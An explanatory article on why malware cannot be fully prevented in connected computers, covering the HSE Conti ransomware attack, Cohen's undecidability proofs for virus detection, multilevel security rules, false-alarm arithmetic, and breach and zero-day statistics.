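# Why malware cannot be fully prevented in connected computers, and how air-gapped and high-assurance systems are secured

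## Malware, connected computers and what assurance means

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the computer's owner. It includes programs that steal files, programs that lock files until the owner pays for a key (ransomware), and programs that copy themselves into other programs (viruses). Nobody can guarantee that an ordinary computer connected to other computers is free of malware. Most organisations install updates, run antivirus software, keep backups and accept that some malware will occasionally get through. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of some industrial plants and spacecraft cannot accept that risk for some of their systems. Some of those systems are air-gapped, meaning that no network connects them to anything less trusted. Some are high-assurance, meaning that their builders can give strong grounds, such as a mathematical proof or long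 hostile testing, for believing that they do what the builders claim and nothing else.

Malware is hard to define because the definition depends partly on the owner's interests. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose, or a nuisance that the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

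### From one email to a national network

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In May 2021 criminals brought down its systems with the Conti ransomware. The attack is a good example because little about it was unusual. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the break-in almost day by day.

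On 16 March the attacker sent an HSE employee a phishing email, a message written to trick its reader, with an Excel file attached. The employee opened the file two days later, and malware ran on the workstation. On 23 March the attacker made sure the malware would survive a restart. On 31 March the antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, Cobalt Strike (for controlling machines remotely) and Mimikatz (for extracting passwords). But the HSE had set the software to monitor only, so it did not block them.

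For five weeks the attacker did nothing that investigators thought significant. On 7 May the attacker explored the network's directory of users and machines and began using administrator accounts. Over the next five days the attacker reached seven hospitals' systems, probably getting into one of them, after many failed logins, through a known flaw that the hospital had not patched. At 1 a.m. on 14 May the attacker ran the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals. The HSE switched off all its systems and cut the health network off from the internet, and many staff went back to pen and paper. The attacker released a decryption key within a week, although the HSE and the government had said they would not pay. Even so, it took until 21 September to recover all the servers and 1,075 of the 1,087 applications.

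The unpatched flaw at that hospital was a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a fix for it, so even a hospital that installed every patch on the day of its release would be exposed to one. PwC described no zero-day in this attack and judged that the attacker used fairly well-known techniques and software throughout.

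A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send it input or touch it. The HSE's attack surface included every mailbox and everyone who read one. The health network was also "flat", in PwC's term. It had few internal divisions, so a machine in one organisation could reach machines in many others. This exposed each hospital to attacks that entered through almost any other organisation on the network.

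People moved Conti from machine to machine in this attack, rather than it spreading by itself like a virus, and PwC says the damage would have been worse if it had spread automatically. There were several chances to stop it. One hospital asked its security supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts, and the supplier said the risk was low. Another hospital passed a warning to the HSE, whose staff wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity had started at the hospital. Ireland's Department of Health, which received an alert on 13 May, installed detection software on most of its systems and blocked the ransomware almost everywhere.

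### Why a general-purpose computer is open to this

Better management would probably have stopped this attack, but computers would still run whatever instructions they receive, which is what the attacker relied on.

Evans explains this through the universal machine, a machine that can simulate any other. It needs only memory that holds numbers, instructions to add one or subtract one, and an instruction to jump to another step if a number is zero. Addition is then a loop that subtracts one from the second number and adds one to the first until the second reaches zero. Multiplication is repeated addition, and building up operations in this way allows the machine to calculate anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. By this argument, the processor in a microwave oven could simulate a smartphone, though very slowly. The same machine can be a word processor at one moment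 and a burglar's tool at the next, depending on its program, which Evans says "is just another part of its input".

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the paper that opened the formal study of viruses, describes what follows when many people use such machines together. Whether a file is data or a program depends on how other programs interpret it. An Excel spreadsheet, for example, can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside Excel. People also share files and can pass on whatever they receive. If Alice can send files to Bob, and Bob can send files to Carol, then something of Alice's can reach Carol, whether or not Bob knows he is passing it on. Cohen's virus spreads this way. It infects one of Alice's programs, and when Bob runs that program, the virus gains Bob's permission to alter his files.

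An infection cannot leave the machine where it starts if that machine shares nothing, and a machine that cannot treat received data as instructions cannot be infected. Cohen, who also proved that no program can detect every virus, concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy then known. He thought isolation unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work, which includes nearly everyone. The HSE's 1,087 applications give some idea of how much code a large organisation runs and how many people wrote it.

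### Secure against whom?

Calling a system "secure" has a definite meaning only with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach.

How safe a computer is depends on the threat model. An accountant's laptop with current patches, macros disabled and a backup in a drawer is reasonably safe from a criminal gang that sends the same infected attachment to a hundred thousand people. The attachment fails on this laptop, and the gang loses nothing by moving on because plenty of the other recipients will be easier targets. But if one of the accountant's clients builds submarines and a foreign intelligence service wants the files, it has no reason to move on. It can find or buy a zero-day, which the patches don't fix, tamper with the laptop before delivery, or pay the office cleaner for access.

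US government documents call this second sort of opponent an advanced persistent threat. CISA (2020), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, defines it in its glossary as an opponent who pursues the same objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders' efforts to resist. Persistence matters as much as skill. A defence that works by making other victims more attractive fails against someone who wants only this particular victim.

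Snow (1999), in *We Need Assurance*, made the same distinction while working at the US National Security Agency (NSA). He argued that commercial security products could counter many attacks by hackers, but not those by economic rivals and nation states. He worried most that the products would create false confidence, because owners who think they are secure act as if they are. The paper is a one-page abstract that gives one practitioner's judgement without data. The products he had in mind are long gone, but his argument has dated less because it depends mainly on how much effort an attacker will make.

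### Features and assurance

The HSE had antivirus software, and an inventory of its security features would have listed it. But on the workstation where the attack began, nobody had updated the software's list of known malware for over a year, so the HSE had no good reason to believe that the software would stop an attack.

Assurance means the grounds for believing that a system has the security properties claimed for it. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, treats it as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. He distinguishes it from policy, which is what the protection should achieve, and from mechanism, which is the passwords, filters and locks meant to achieve it. Snow puts more weight on the activities that build confidence, and adds that the system must have the desired properties "and only those properties". A tester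 can check a list of features item by item, but it is much harder to show that the system does nothing else, such as run a hidden function or let an attacker in when given an unusual input. Much of the work on a high-assurance system goes into showing this.

Snow claimed that most attacks of his day came from failures of assurance rather than of function. He explained that the market supplied so little assurance because careful design, documentation and testing raise a product's cost and delay its launch. Anderson adds that buyers mostly cannot measure security, so bad products drive out good ones. This gives visible measures an advantage. For example, Anderson recounts in *Security Engineering* that airport screeners find fewer than half of the real weapons that pass through. The US government spent billions on screening, yet about $100 million spent on stronger cockpit doors removed most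 of the risk.

Assurance also weakens with time. Governments long relied on formal evaluation schemes, such as the American Orange Book and its successor, the Common Criteria, in which an examiner graded a product once. Anderson thinks most people would now find it quaint to trust a device because a laboratory tested it five years ago. Makers of phones and laptops used to rely on monthly patches, while makers of cars and medical devices relied on heavy testing before sale. Now that cars and medical devices are online too, they need patches as well as testing. Part of the assurance in any product is therefore a guess about how long and how diligently its maker will keep fixing it.

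Nobody can examine every part of a modern computer with equal care, so designers identify the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. On an ordinary desktop, it includes the processor, the firmware that starts the machine, and the core of the operating system with its device drivers. The software alone comes to millions of lines of code. Programs outside the trusted computing base can be buggy or hostile without breaking the rules, so people who need high assurance try to make the base very small.

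Even a perfect trusted computing base enforces only the rules it has. Ransomware that runs with a user's own permissions can encrypt every file that user may change without breaking any of those rules. *Computer Viruses: Prevention, Detection, and Treatment* notes that a strong trusted computing base at least forces a virus to infect users one at a time and protects the records that help investigators trace the infection. Once the virus has infected every user, though, it no longer matters whether the base is sound.

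### Accidents and attacks

Long before malware existed, engineers had learned to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Their methods address safety, which here concerns faults that occur by chance, but may not be enough for security, which concerns an opponent who goes looking for the fault. *Schneider on Security* attributes the difference to incentives, since people design attacks to get the result they want, while lightning and stray particles damage components at rates that nobody controls.

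Suppose a program fails on exactly one input out of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs a second would need more than half a million years, on average, to hit it. The flaw hardly matters if the machine receives only random inputs, but an attacker who reads the code and finds the bad input will send it on the first attempt.

Backup computers also protect less well against attacks than against random faults. If a computer fails on one flight in 10,000, and a second one fails independently at the same rate, both fail together on about one flight in 100 million. But two identical computers running the same software have the same vulnerabilities, so an exploit that works on one will normally work on the other. Snow made the same point about assurance, arguing that methods barely adequate in a benign environment will fail in a malicious one. Since protection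 against accidents may not stop an attacker, a good safety record is weak evidence of security.

### Levels, sides and gaps

Governments sort secrets into levels such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the handling of these levels into a rule for computers, now known as the Bell-LaPadula rule:

- No reading up: a program may not read data from a level above its own.
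- No writing down: a program may not write data to a level below its own.

The ban on writing down exists because of malware. A cleared officer may unknowingly run a program with hidden instructions, which can then read whatever the officer can read. The ban leaves the program no permitted way to pass what it finds to a lower level. But the ban protects only secrecy. Cohen pointed out that a virus can still spread from less secret levels to more secret ones.

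Most governments now keep each classification level on its own machines and network, which is simpler than trusting one machine to keep several levels separate. At a boundary between two of these networks, the more sensitive network is called the high side and the less sensitive one the low side.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. The official US definition, which CISA reproduces, requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only by hand, under human control. Under this definition, a technician can still carry a memory stick from one side to the other, along with any malware on it.

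Someone who has to secure such a system, or judge whether another organisation has done so, faces the tasks in a fairly natural order. Before buying anything, they have to decide what anyone can honestly promise about keeping malware out. Then they estimate the risk that remains if the system stays connected, to judge whether isolation is worth its considerable cost. If it is, they isolate the system, but people still need to move data in and out, so they have to control the transfers. The controls run on software, and it makes sense to keep the core of that software small enough to prove correct. A proof does not cover a chip that someone altered at the factory, or an administrator who takes bribes, so suppliers and staff need checking too. Outsiders then audit the result and try to break it. After that, the system needs maintenance, often for decades and sometimes on equipment that nobody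 can reach, and every update brings in more code from outside.

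## Deciding what a malware detector can promise

No antivirus company can guarantee that its product will flag every malicious program and no harmless ones on an ordinary computer. Fred Cohen proved in 1984 that such perfect detection is impossible for viruses, and the same reasoning extends to nearly every other kind of malware. A buyer can still choose which mistakes the detector makes, and most product descriptions understate how much this choice matters.

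### Cohen's definition and proof

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The definition does not require the program to do harm. Cohen describes a benign virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can decompress the program later. A compiler, which translates human-written code into machine instructions, also counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Leaving harm out of the definition makes detection easier, because the detector does not have to know what the owner wants.

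Even this easier problem has no general solution. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a short proof:

1. Suppose that someone has built a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and it returns "virus" if the program can infect others and "clean" if it cannot.
2. An attacker writes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", with a copy of D inside it. When CV runs, it applies D to CV's own text.
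3. If D returns "virus", CV stops without infecting anything. If D returns "clean", CV infects another program.
4. So if D returns "virus", CV never infects anything. It is not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D returns "clean", CV does infect other programs. It is a virus, and D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Detection is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every input. Improving D doesn't help, because the attacker can put the improved version inside a new CV.

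In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the proof, which Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. If D is itself a virus, CV spreads an infection just by running D, so D can correctly return "virus". Strictly, then, the proof rules out only detectors that are not viruses. Few buyers would want a detector that is a virus, and Cohen had already closed the gap in 1989 with a more formal proof.

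### Does the proof depend on a trick?

CV looks contrived. Perhaps a detector could still be perfect on every program that someone might write for an ordinary purpose.

Evans gives a different proof that answers most of this objection. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem.

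A perfect virus detector is impossible because it could be used to determine, for every program, whether that program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Given any program P, we can build a second program that runs P but redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the computer's files. When P finishes, the second program discards the copy, so that P cannot infect anything, and then infects a file itself. The second program is a virus if P finishes and not otherwise, so correctly classifying it would reveal whether P finishes.

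For example, P could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. To classify the combined program, a detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Turing's own proof does use a self-contradicting program much like Cohen's, but the combined program contains no detector and does not contradict one, so the difficulty isn't confined to self-contradicting programs.

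Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, raise nearly the opposite objection, that Cohen's proof has little to do with viruses. If the infection step in CV is replaced with something harmless, such as setting a number to zero, the same argument shows that no program can perfectly detect programs that do this. They are right, but this is bad news for defenders because the argument works for almost any behaviour a detector might look for.

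Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the general version. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. This covers sending files to a stranger, deleting records and running a hidden function on a certain date. A better definition of malware than Cohen's doesn't avoid the problem if it is still about behaviour. A detector can decide questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a particular string of bytes, but an attacker can usually change the text and keep the behaviour.

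These theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A real machine that runs long enough must return to an earlier state, and will then repeat itself forever. In principle, a detector could simulate each program until it either finished or repeated a state. But Evans points out that even 16 kilobytes of memory, about the least that anyone sells, can be in 2^131,072 different states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe has about 80 digits.

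Running a suspicious program in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, can't prove that the program is harmless either. The tester has to stop at some point, and the program might have infected a file one step later. It might also infect files only on a date or with an input that the tester didn't try.

### Viruses that mutate

Cohen left the mathematical meaning of "infect" rather loose. In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), Leonard Adleman, who had suggested the name "virus" to Cohen, formally defined a virus as a computable function that turns every program into an infected version of that program. On any given input, the infected version does one of three things: it injures, ignoring the original program's job and doing something that is the same for every infected program; it does the original job but also infects other programs; or it only imitates the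 original. The definition also covers malware that does damage without spreading. Adleman proved that recognising viruses in this sense is harder than the halting problem, so even a machine given the answer to every halting question couldn't do it.

By Cohen's theorem, every detector misjudges some program, but a different detector might judge that program correctly. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a defender who has captured a particular virus can always write a perfect detector for that one virus.

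David Chess and Steve White proved in 2000 that, for some viruses, no detector can correctly classify every possible descendant. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes their example, a virus W that applies a small subroutine to its own text. W exits if the subroutine returns "true" and spreads if it returns "false". When it spreads, it can replace the subroutine with a random program, so any detector C could become the subroutine of some descendant. If C flags that descendant, the descendant exits without spreading, so it isn't a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C passes it, it spreads, and C has missed a virus. Selçuk and colleagues note that the result holds even if the defender doesn't mind what C does with every other virus.

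In practice, random replacement would almost never produce a working detector, and the result applies only to detectors that make no errors. A detector that flagged everything built like W would catch all of W's descendants but would also raise a few false alarms. Chess and White extend Cohen's result by showing that even having a copy of the virus and understanding it completely does not guarantee a perfect detector.

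Commercial scanners have an easier problem than the ones in these theorems, since they mostly look for known viruses of limited length. Diomidis Spinellis proved in 2003 that detecting even these viruses with perfect reliability is NP-complete if they mutate. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly.

His proof uses a virus that tests a logical formula as it reproduces, such as "(A or B) and not A", where A and B can each be true or false. The virus carries the formula, a counter that starts at zero and a flag that starts as "false". Each new generation tries the next combination of values, sets the flag to "true" if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. After four generations, the virus has tried all four combinations, and its flag is "true" because the formula is true when A is false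 and B is true.

Suppose a scanner finds a program with the counter at four and the flag at "true". To determine whether this program descends from the original virus, the scanner has to check whether any combination of values makes the formula true. This is easy with two variables, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations. Determining whether a formula can be true is an NP-complete problem, so perfectly reliable detection of this virus is at least as hard.

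Spinellis also suggests a faster scanner, which would flag every program that has this formula, whatever its counter and flag. It would occasionally flag a program that could never have descended from the virus, but hardly anyone would mind, and its running time would grow only in proportion to the length of the file. Limiting the virus's length therefore makes an otherwise impossible problem solvable, though slowly in the worst case, and accepting a few false alarms makes detection fast.

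### Cohen's infection experiments

In November 1983, Cohen tested how quickly a virus would spread among real users, a question the theorems do not cover. He used a VAX 11/750, a multi-user computer running Unix, with the administrators' permission. He avoided exploiting bugs because he wanted to test the system's rules rather than mistakes in its code.

The virus took eight hours to write. Cohen put it at the start of a new program called vd, which drew diagrams of Unix structures, and used the system's bulletin board to offer vd to other users. He triggered every infection by hand, did no damage and built in traces so that the virus could not spread unnoticed. In each of five attacks, he gained full rights over the system in under an hour. The fastest attack took less than five minutes, and the average was under 30. Each infection took less than half a second, so users noticed no delay,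 and even people who knew about the attack ended up with infected programs.

Cohen later measured how people shared files on Unix systems and found a likely reason for the speed. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them, and a virus that runs with an administrator's permissions can change almost anything. He suggested that administrators use a separate account for everyday work. The administrators of the first machine had banned further security experiments.

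In July 1984 Cohen repeated the attack on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rule against reading up and writing down. He had never used an 1108, and the programmer who helped him hadn't used one in five years. They got their first infection after 18 hours on the machine, and after 26 hours demonstrated the virus to about ten administrators, programmers and security officers. The virus had about 250 lines of code and command files, and each infection was slow, taking 20 seconds.

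The virus spread between users and from a lower level to a higher one without breaking the rule, because a user at the higher level is allowed to read and run a program from the lower level. The virus can then alter or destroy anything that user can alter, though it cannot send secrets to the lower level.

This was a prototype on a dedicated machine, so it doesn't show how fast the virus would have spread in normal use. The Unix figures come from five trials on one system more than 40 years ago. Still, one success is enough to show that the Bell-LaPadula rule doesn't stop viruses, and later hardware changes don't affect that conclusion.

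### Three ways to limit infection

Cohen's virus needs people who share files, people who pass on what they receive, and computers that can treat data as instructions. He worked out what happens if a system lacks any one of these.

If a computer doesn't share any information with other systems, nothing can reach it from outside. In practice, an air gap comes closest to this, provided that nobody carries files across it.

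Limiting sharing limits how far a virus can spread. The simplest way to do this is to divide users into groups that exchange nothing with one another, as network administrators do when they split a network into separate segments. The Biba rule is more selective. It reverses Bell-LaPadula and ranks data by trustworthiness instead of secrecy. A program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy, so an unvetted download cannot reach a critical program. Applying Biba and Bell-LaPadula together with the same divisions isolates the levels, because data may not move between them in either direction.

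Cohen also proposed keeping a list of everyone who has influenced each file. Alice might then accept a file that Bob and Carol had both worked on, but not a file from either of them alone. Software companies do something similar when they require a second programmer to approve every change. But tracking influence precisely is also NP-complete, so a practical system has to overestimate it and refuse some harmless files. Cohen argued that such a system becomes less and less usable for sharing and moves towards isolation.

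The remaining option is to stop treating incoming data as instructions. A mail system that can only display text cannot be infected by a message. Pocket calculators with fixed functions work this way, and organisations approximate it by disabling macros or accepting only simple file formats. But the restriction has to cover everything the data can influence. Thimbleby and colleagues criticise the belief that write-protecting programs makes them safe. A protected program may start another program named in a data file, and a virus that changes the file can make it start the wrong one.

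### What a detector can still do

The theorems show that any detector that always finishes will make some mistakes. They don't determine how many it will make, or whether those will be missed viruses or false alarms. A detector can catch every virus by flagging every file or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, as Evans notes, but useful products fall somewhere between these extremes.

A practical compromise is to let the detector return "don't know". Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool from 2005 that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Its makers tested it on 21 variants of three email worms, which are programs that spread by mailing themselves. It detected all 14 variants of Netsky and Bagle but none of the seven variants of Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. In a separate test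 on harmless programs, it passed 97.78% and could not take the other 2.22% apart for analysis. The test was small and is now old, but every detector's owner has to decide whether to run programs that the tool cannot analyse. An ordinary office would probably run them so that its staff could get on with their work. No theorem prevents the owner of a high-assurance system from refusing them all.

Allow-listing takes refusal further by letting the computer run only programs the owner has approved in advance. The computer then only has to check whether a file's text is identical to that of an approved file, without judging whether the program is malicious. It can do this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents that in practice differ whenever the files do.

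Someone still has to decide which programs to approve, and a malicious program on the list will run like any other. Spinellis points out that comparing software with known-good versions requires a clean system to start from and cannot show whether software of unknown origin is malicious. Allow-listing also checks programs rather than the data they open, so an approved spreadsheet program may run macros from an unapproved file, and an approved music player with a vulnerability may run instructions hidden in a song.

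Another approach is to restrict the programs people can write, since the theorems concern languages that can express any computation. In the simple machine that Evans uses, for example, a program that never jumps back to an earlier step always finishes, so the halting problem is trivial for such programs. Thimbleby and colleagues warn that a language too weak for general computation may still allow programs that copy themselves, so its designer must also remove the ability to alter other programs. It can also still be possible to prove that a particular program behaves well, because undecidability rules out only a method that works for all programs.

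A computer can also block an action when a program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this could not work perfectly. The difficulty is specifying which actions to block, because legitimate programs and malware can take the same ones. For example, compilers and viruses both write new programs.

### Ten malicious files among a million

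Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if malware is rare. Suppose an organisation scans 1 million files, of which 10 are malicious, with a detector that flags 99.9% of malicious files and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

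Only about 1% of the alarms are real. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing them all takes more than six 40-hour weeks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of what it was. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the analyst's workload.

A buyer who sees "99.9% accurate" on a product should ask for the false-alarm rate separately and work out how many false alarms it would mean for the number of files the organisation handles. Refusing every flagged file saves the analyst's time but also blocks about 1,000 harmless files. That policy may be tolerable on a machine that controls a pump and receives three files a month, but it would be much harder to accept in a hospital.

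The 99.9% detection rate also applies only to malware that resembles the samples in the seller's tests. Cohen's example virus marked infected programs with the line "1234567". He showed that a detector could catch the virus by looking for that line, and that the virus could escape by using "123456" instead. An attacker targeting a particular victim can buy the same detector and change the malware until the detector no longer flags it. The detector could then miss all of that attacker's files, whatever its detection rate in the tests.

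## Estimating the risk that remains in a connected system

An organisation deciding whether to isolate a system needs to know how likely an attacker is to get in if the system stays connected. Most of the risk arises because large programs contain many flaws, fixes arrive late, and people fall for tricks, while an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. The theorems about detectors don't help estimate this risk. Even a perfect virus detector might not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

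### Ten thousand machines

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines, each with a 0.05% chance of being compromised in a given year. The rate is invented but would be a good one, equivalent to one compromise per machine every 2,000 years on average. If compromises are independent, the chance that none of the machines is compromised that year is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 99%, and the average is five a year.

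Halving the risk per machine lowers the 99% only to 92%. To bring it down to 1%, the organisation would have to cut the risk per machine by a factor of 500, to about one in a million. It could also reach 1% with the same level of security and only 20 machines.

The risks to machines in one organisation are not independent, though, because the machines share software and administrators. Suppose the only danger is a flaw shared by all 10,000 machines, with a 0.05% chance each year that someone exploits it on all of them at once. Each machine still has a 0.05% annual risk, and the long-run average is still five compromised machines a year. But the chance of any compromise in a given year is 0.05%, compared with 99% if the risks were independent, and any compromise affects all 10,000 machines.

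Real networks are somewhere in between. Suppose that each year every machine has an independent 0.04% risk of compromise, and there is also a 1% chance of an attack that compromises 100 machines at random. The risk per machine is again 0.05%, and the chance of at least one compromise is 98%. But about once a century, 100 or more machines are now compromised in a single year, which would practically never happen if the risks were independent. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate how often an attacker gets in and understate the organisation's losses when one does.

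The calculation also assumes that attacks are random, but a determined attacker looks for the weakest machine and tries again after failing. Nobody can therefore measure the 0.05% once and rely on it. One compromised machine also endangers others on its network, as happened in Ireland's health service.

Defenders can use the same multiplication. An attacker usually wants more than control of one laptop. If the attacker has to complete five more steps, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping each one, only about 3% of attacks succeed. This estimate also assumes that the chances of stopping each step are independent, but an attacker who switches off the monitoring may defeat the defenses at several steps at once.

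Defenders do get these extra chances in practice, but fewer against spies. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that victims' own staff noticed the attack first in 52% of its 2025 investigations, and that the median intruder had been inside for 14 days. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden means of access that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so they could no longer find out how those intruders got in.

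### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, the largest recent collection. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms, supplied data. Excluding breaches that came from staff errors or misuse, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by abusing passwords or other credentials in 13%. People played some unintentional part, such as falling for a trick, in 62% of all breaches.

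Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credential theft lost first place for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Part of the change comes from a separate category Verizon added this year for pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee. Without the new category, credentials would have stood at 16%. They also appear at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other route.

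Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year from large extortion and espionage campaigns. This may have raised the share for exploitation, because one such campaign can reach hundreds of victims through a single flaw. But exploits have also been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for six years in a row. They accounted for 32% in 2025, followed by voice phishing at 11%, while email phishing fell to 6%.

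These shares are easy to misread as probabilities. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns that ransomware's presence in 48% of breaches doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it. If a company had a 10% chance of a breach each year, and its breaches followed the general pattern, its chance of a breach that began with an exploit would be about 3%. Verizon's data can't be used to estimate a company's yearly chance of a breach, because it leaves out organisations that weren't breached. Removing every vulnerability would cut the risk by less than 31%, since some attackers would switch to other methods, such as deceiving help-desk staff by phone.

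Verizon's data include a breach only if somebody notices it and a contributor hears of it. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to be included. The figures therefore describe ordinary businesses much better than they describe armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### Zero-days and the time left for patching

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as a zero-day only if Google's threat-intelligence group knows that attackers exploited it before a patch was public. It reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

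The true number must be at least 90, but nobody knows how much higher it is. All 90 flaws now have patches, so the count leaves out any zero-day that is still unpatched. The trend is hard to interpret because the count rises when detection improves and falls when attackers get better at hiding. For example, browsers fell to less than 10% of the total. The Google team thinks this is partly because browser makers' improvements are working and partly because attackers have become harder to detect.

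Of the 90 flaws, 43 were in products for organisations, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. The team counted 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, but it expects this count is too low because many such devices can't run detection software. For the first time, the team attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. An attacker with enough money therefore doesn't need the skill to find zero-days.

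Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw differ enormously:

- Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a mean of −7 days for 2025, which puts the average first attack a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024 in the same series.
- Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, which concerns flaws that are already public, describes a fall from 745 days to 44.
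- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and measures from the day a flaw receives its public catalogue entry, called a CVE.

Much of the disagreement comes from which flaws each company includes and when it starts counting. Averages can also mislead. If attackers exploit three flaws 63 days before the patch and seven flaws 17 days after it, the mean is −7 days, yet an owner who installs each patch within two weeks of its release fixes seven of the ten flaws before attackers exploit them. Zero-days can dominate such samples. They made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2023, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024).

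VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives a more useful figure for planning. Of the 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% on or before the day the CVE was published. The share was 23.6% in 2024, and Garrity found 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Some of these flaws were not zero-days, because makers had sometimes announced a flaw before it received a CVE, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Defenders therefore had some public warning before the first known attack for roughly three-quarters of exploited flaws.

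Most organisations don't fix flaws in time, even when warned that attackers are exploiting them. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are the ones most worth fixing. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

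If 16 flaws arrive over a year and each stays open for 43 days, about two are open somewhere in the organisation on an average day. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians and counts a flaw as open until the last machine has the patch. But it leaves out zero-days and flaws that nobody fixes.

Verizon also tracked individual instances of these flaws, using more than a billion scanning records from one supplier. After a week, 60–70% were still open, a share that had barely changed in four years even though organisations had bought better tools and faced stricter rules. In its latest directive, CISA asks US agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Organisations that pay for scanning probably patch faster than those that don't. Isolated systems often wait even longer because someone has to carry the update in.

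### Are there too many flaws for fixing to help?

Fast patching removes the flaws that defenders know about. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a 2014 talk, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, because the answer determines how much patching helps. If a program has 100 flaws and its maker fixes 50 at random, there is a 50% chance that the fixes include a flaw that an attacker secretly knows about. If the program has 100,000 flaws, fixing 50 reduces that chance to 0.05%.

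Geer proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities for ten times what anyone else would pay and then publish them all. He accepted that this would work only if vulnerabilities were sparse. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, writing in *The Atlantic* that year, thought they were plentiful. If so, the flaws American agencies find would mostly differ from those Chinese agencies find, and fixing the ones the Americans found would do little to stop Chinese attacks.

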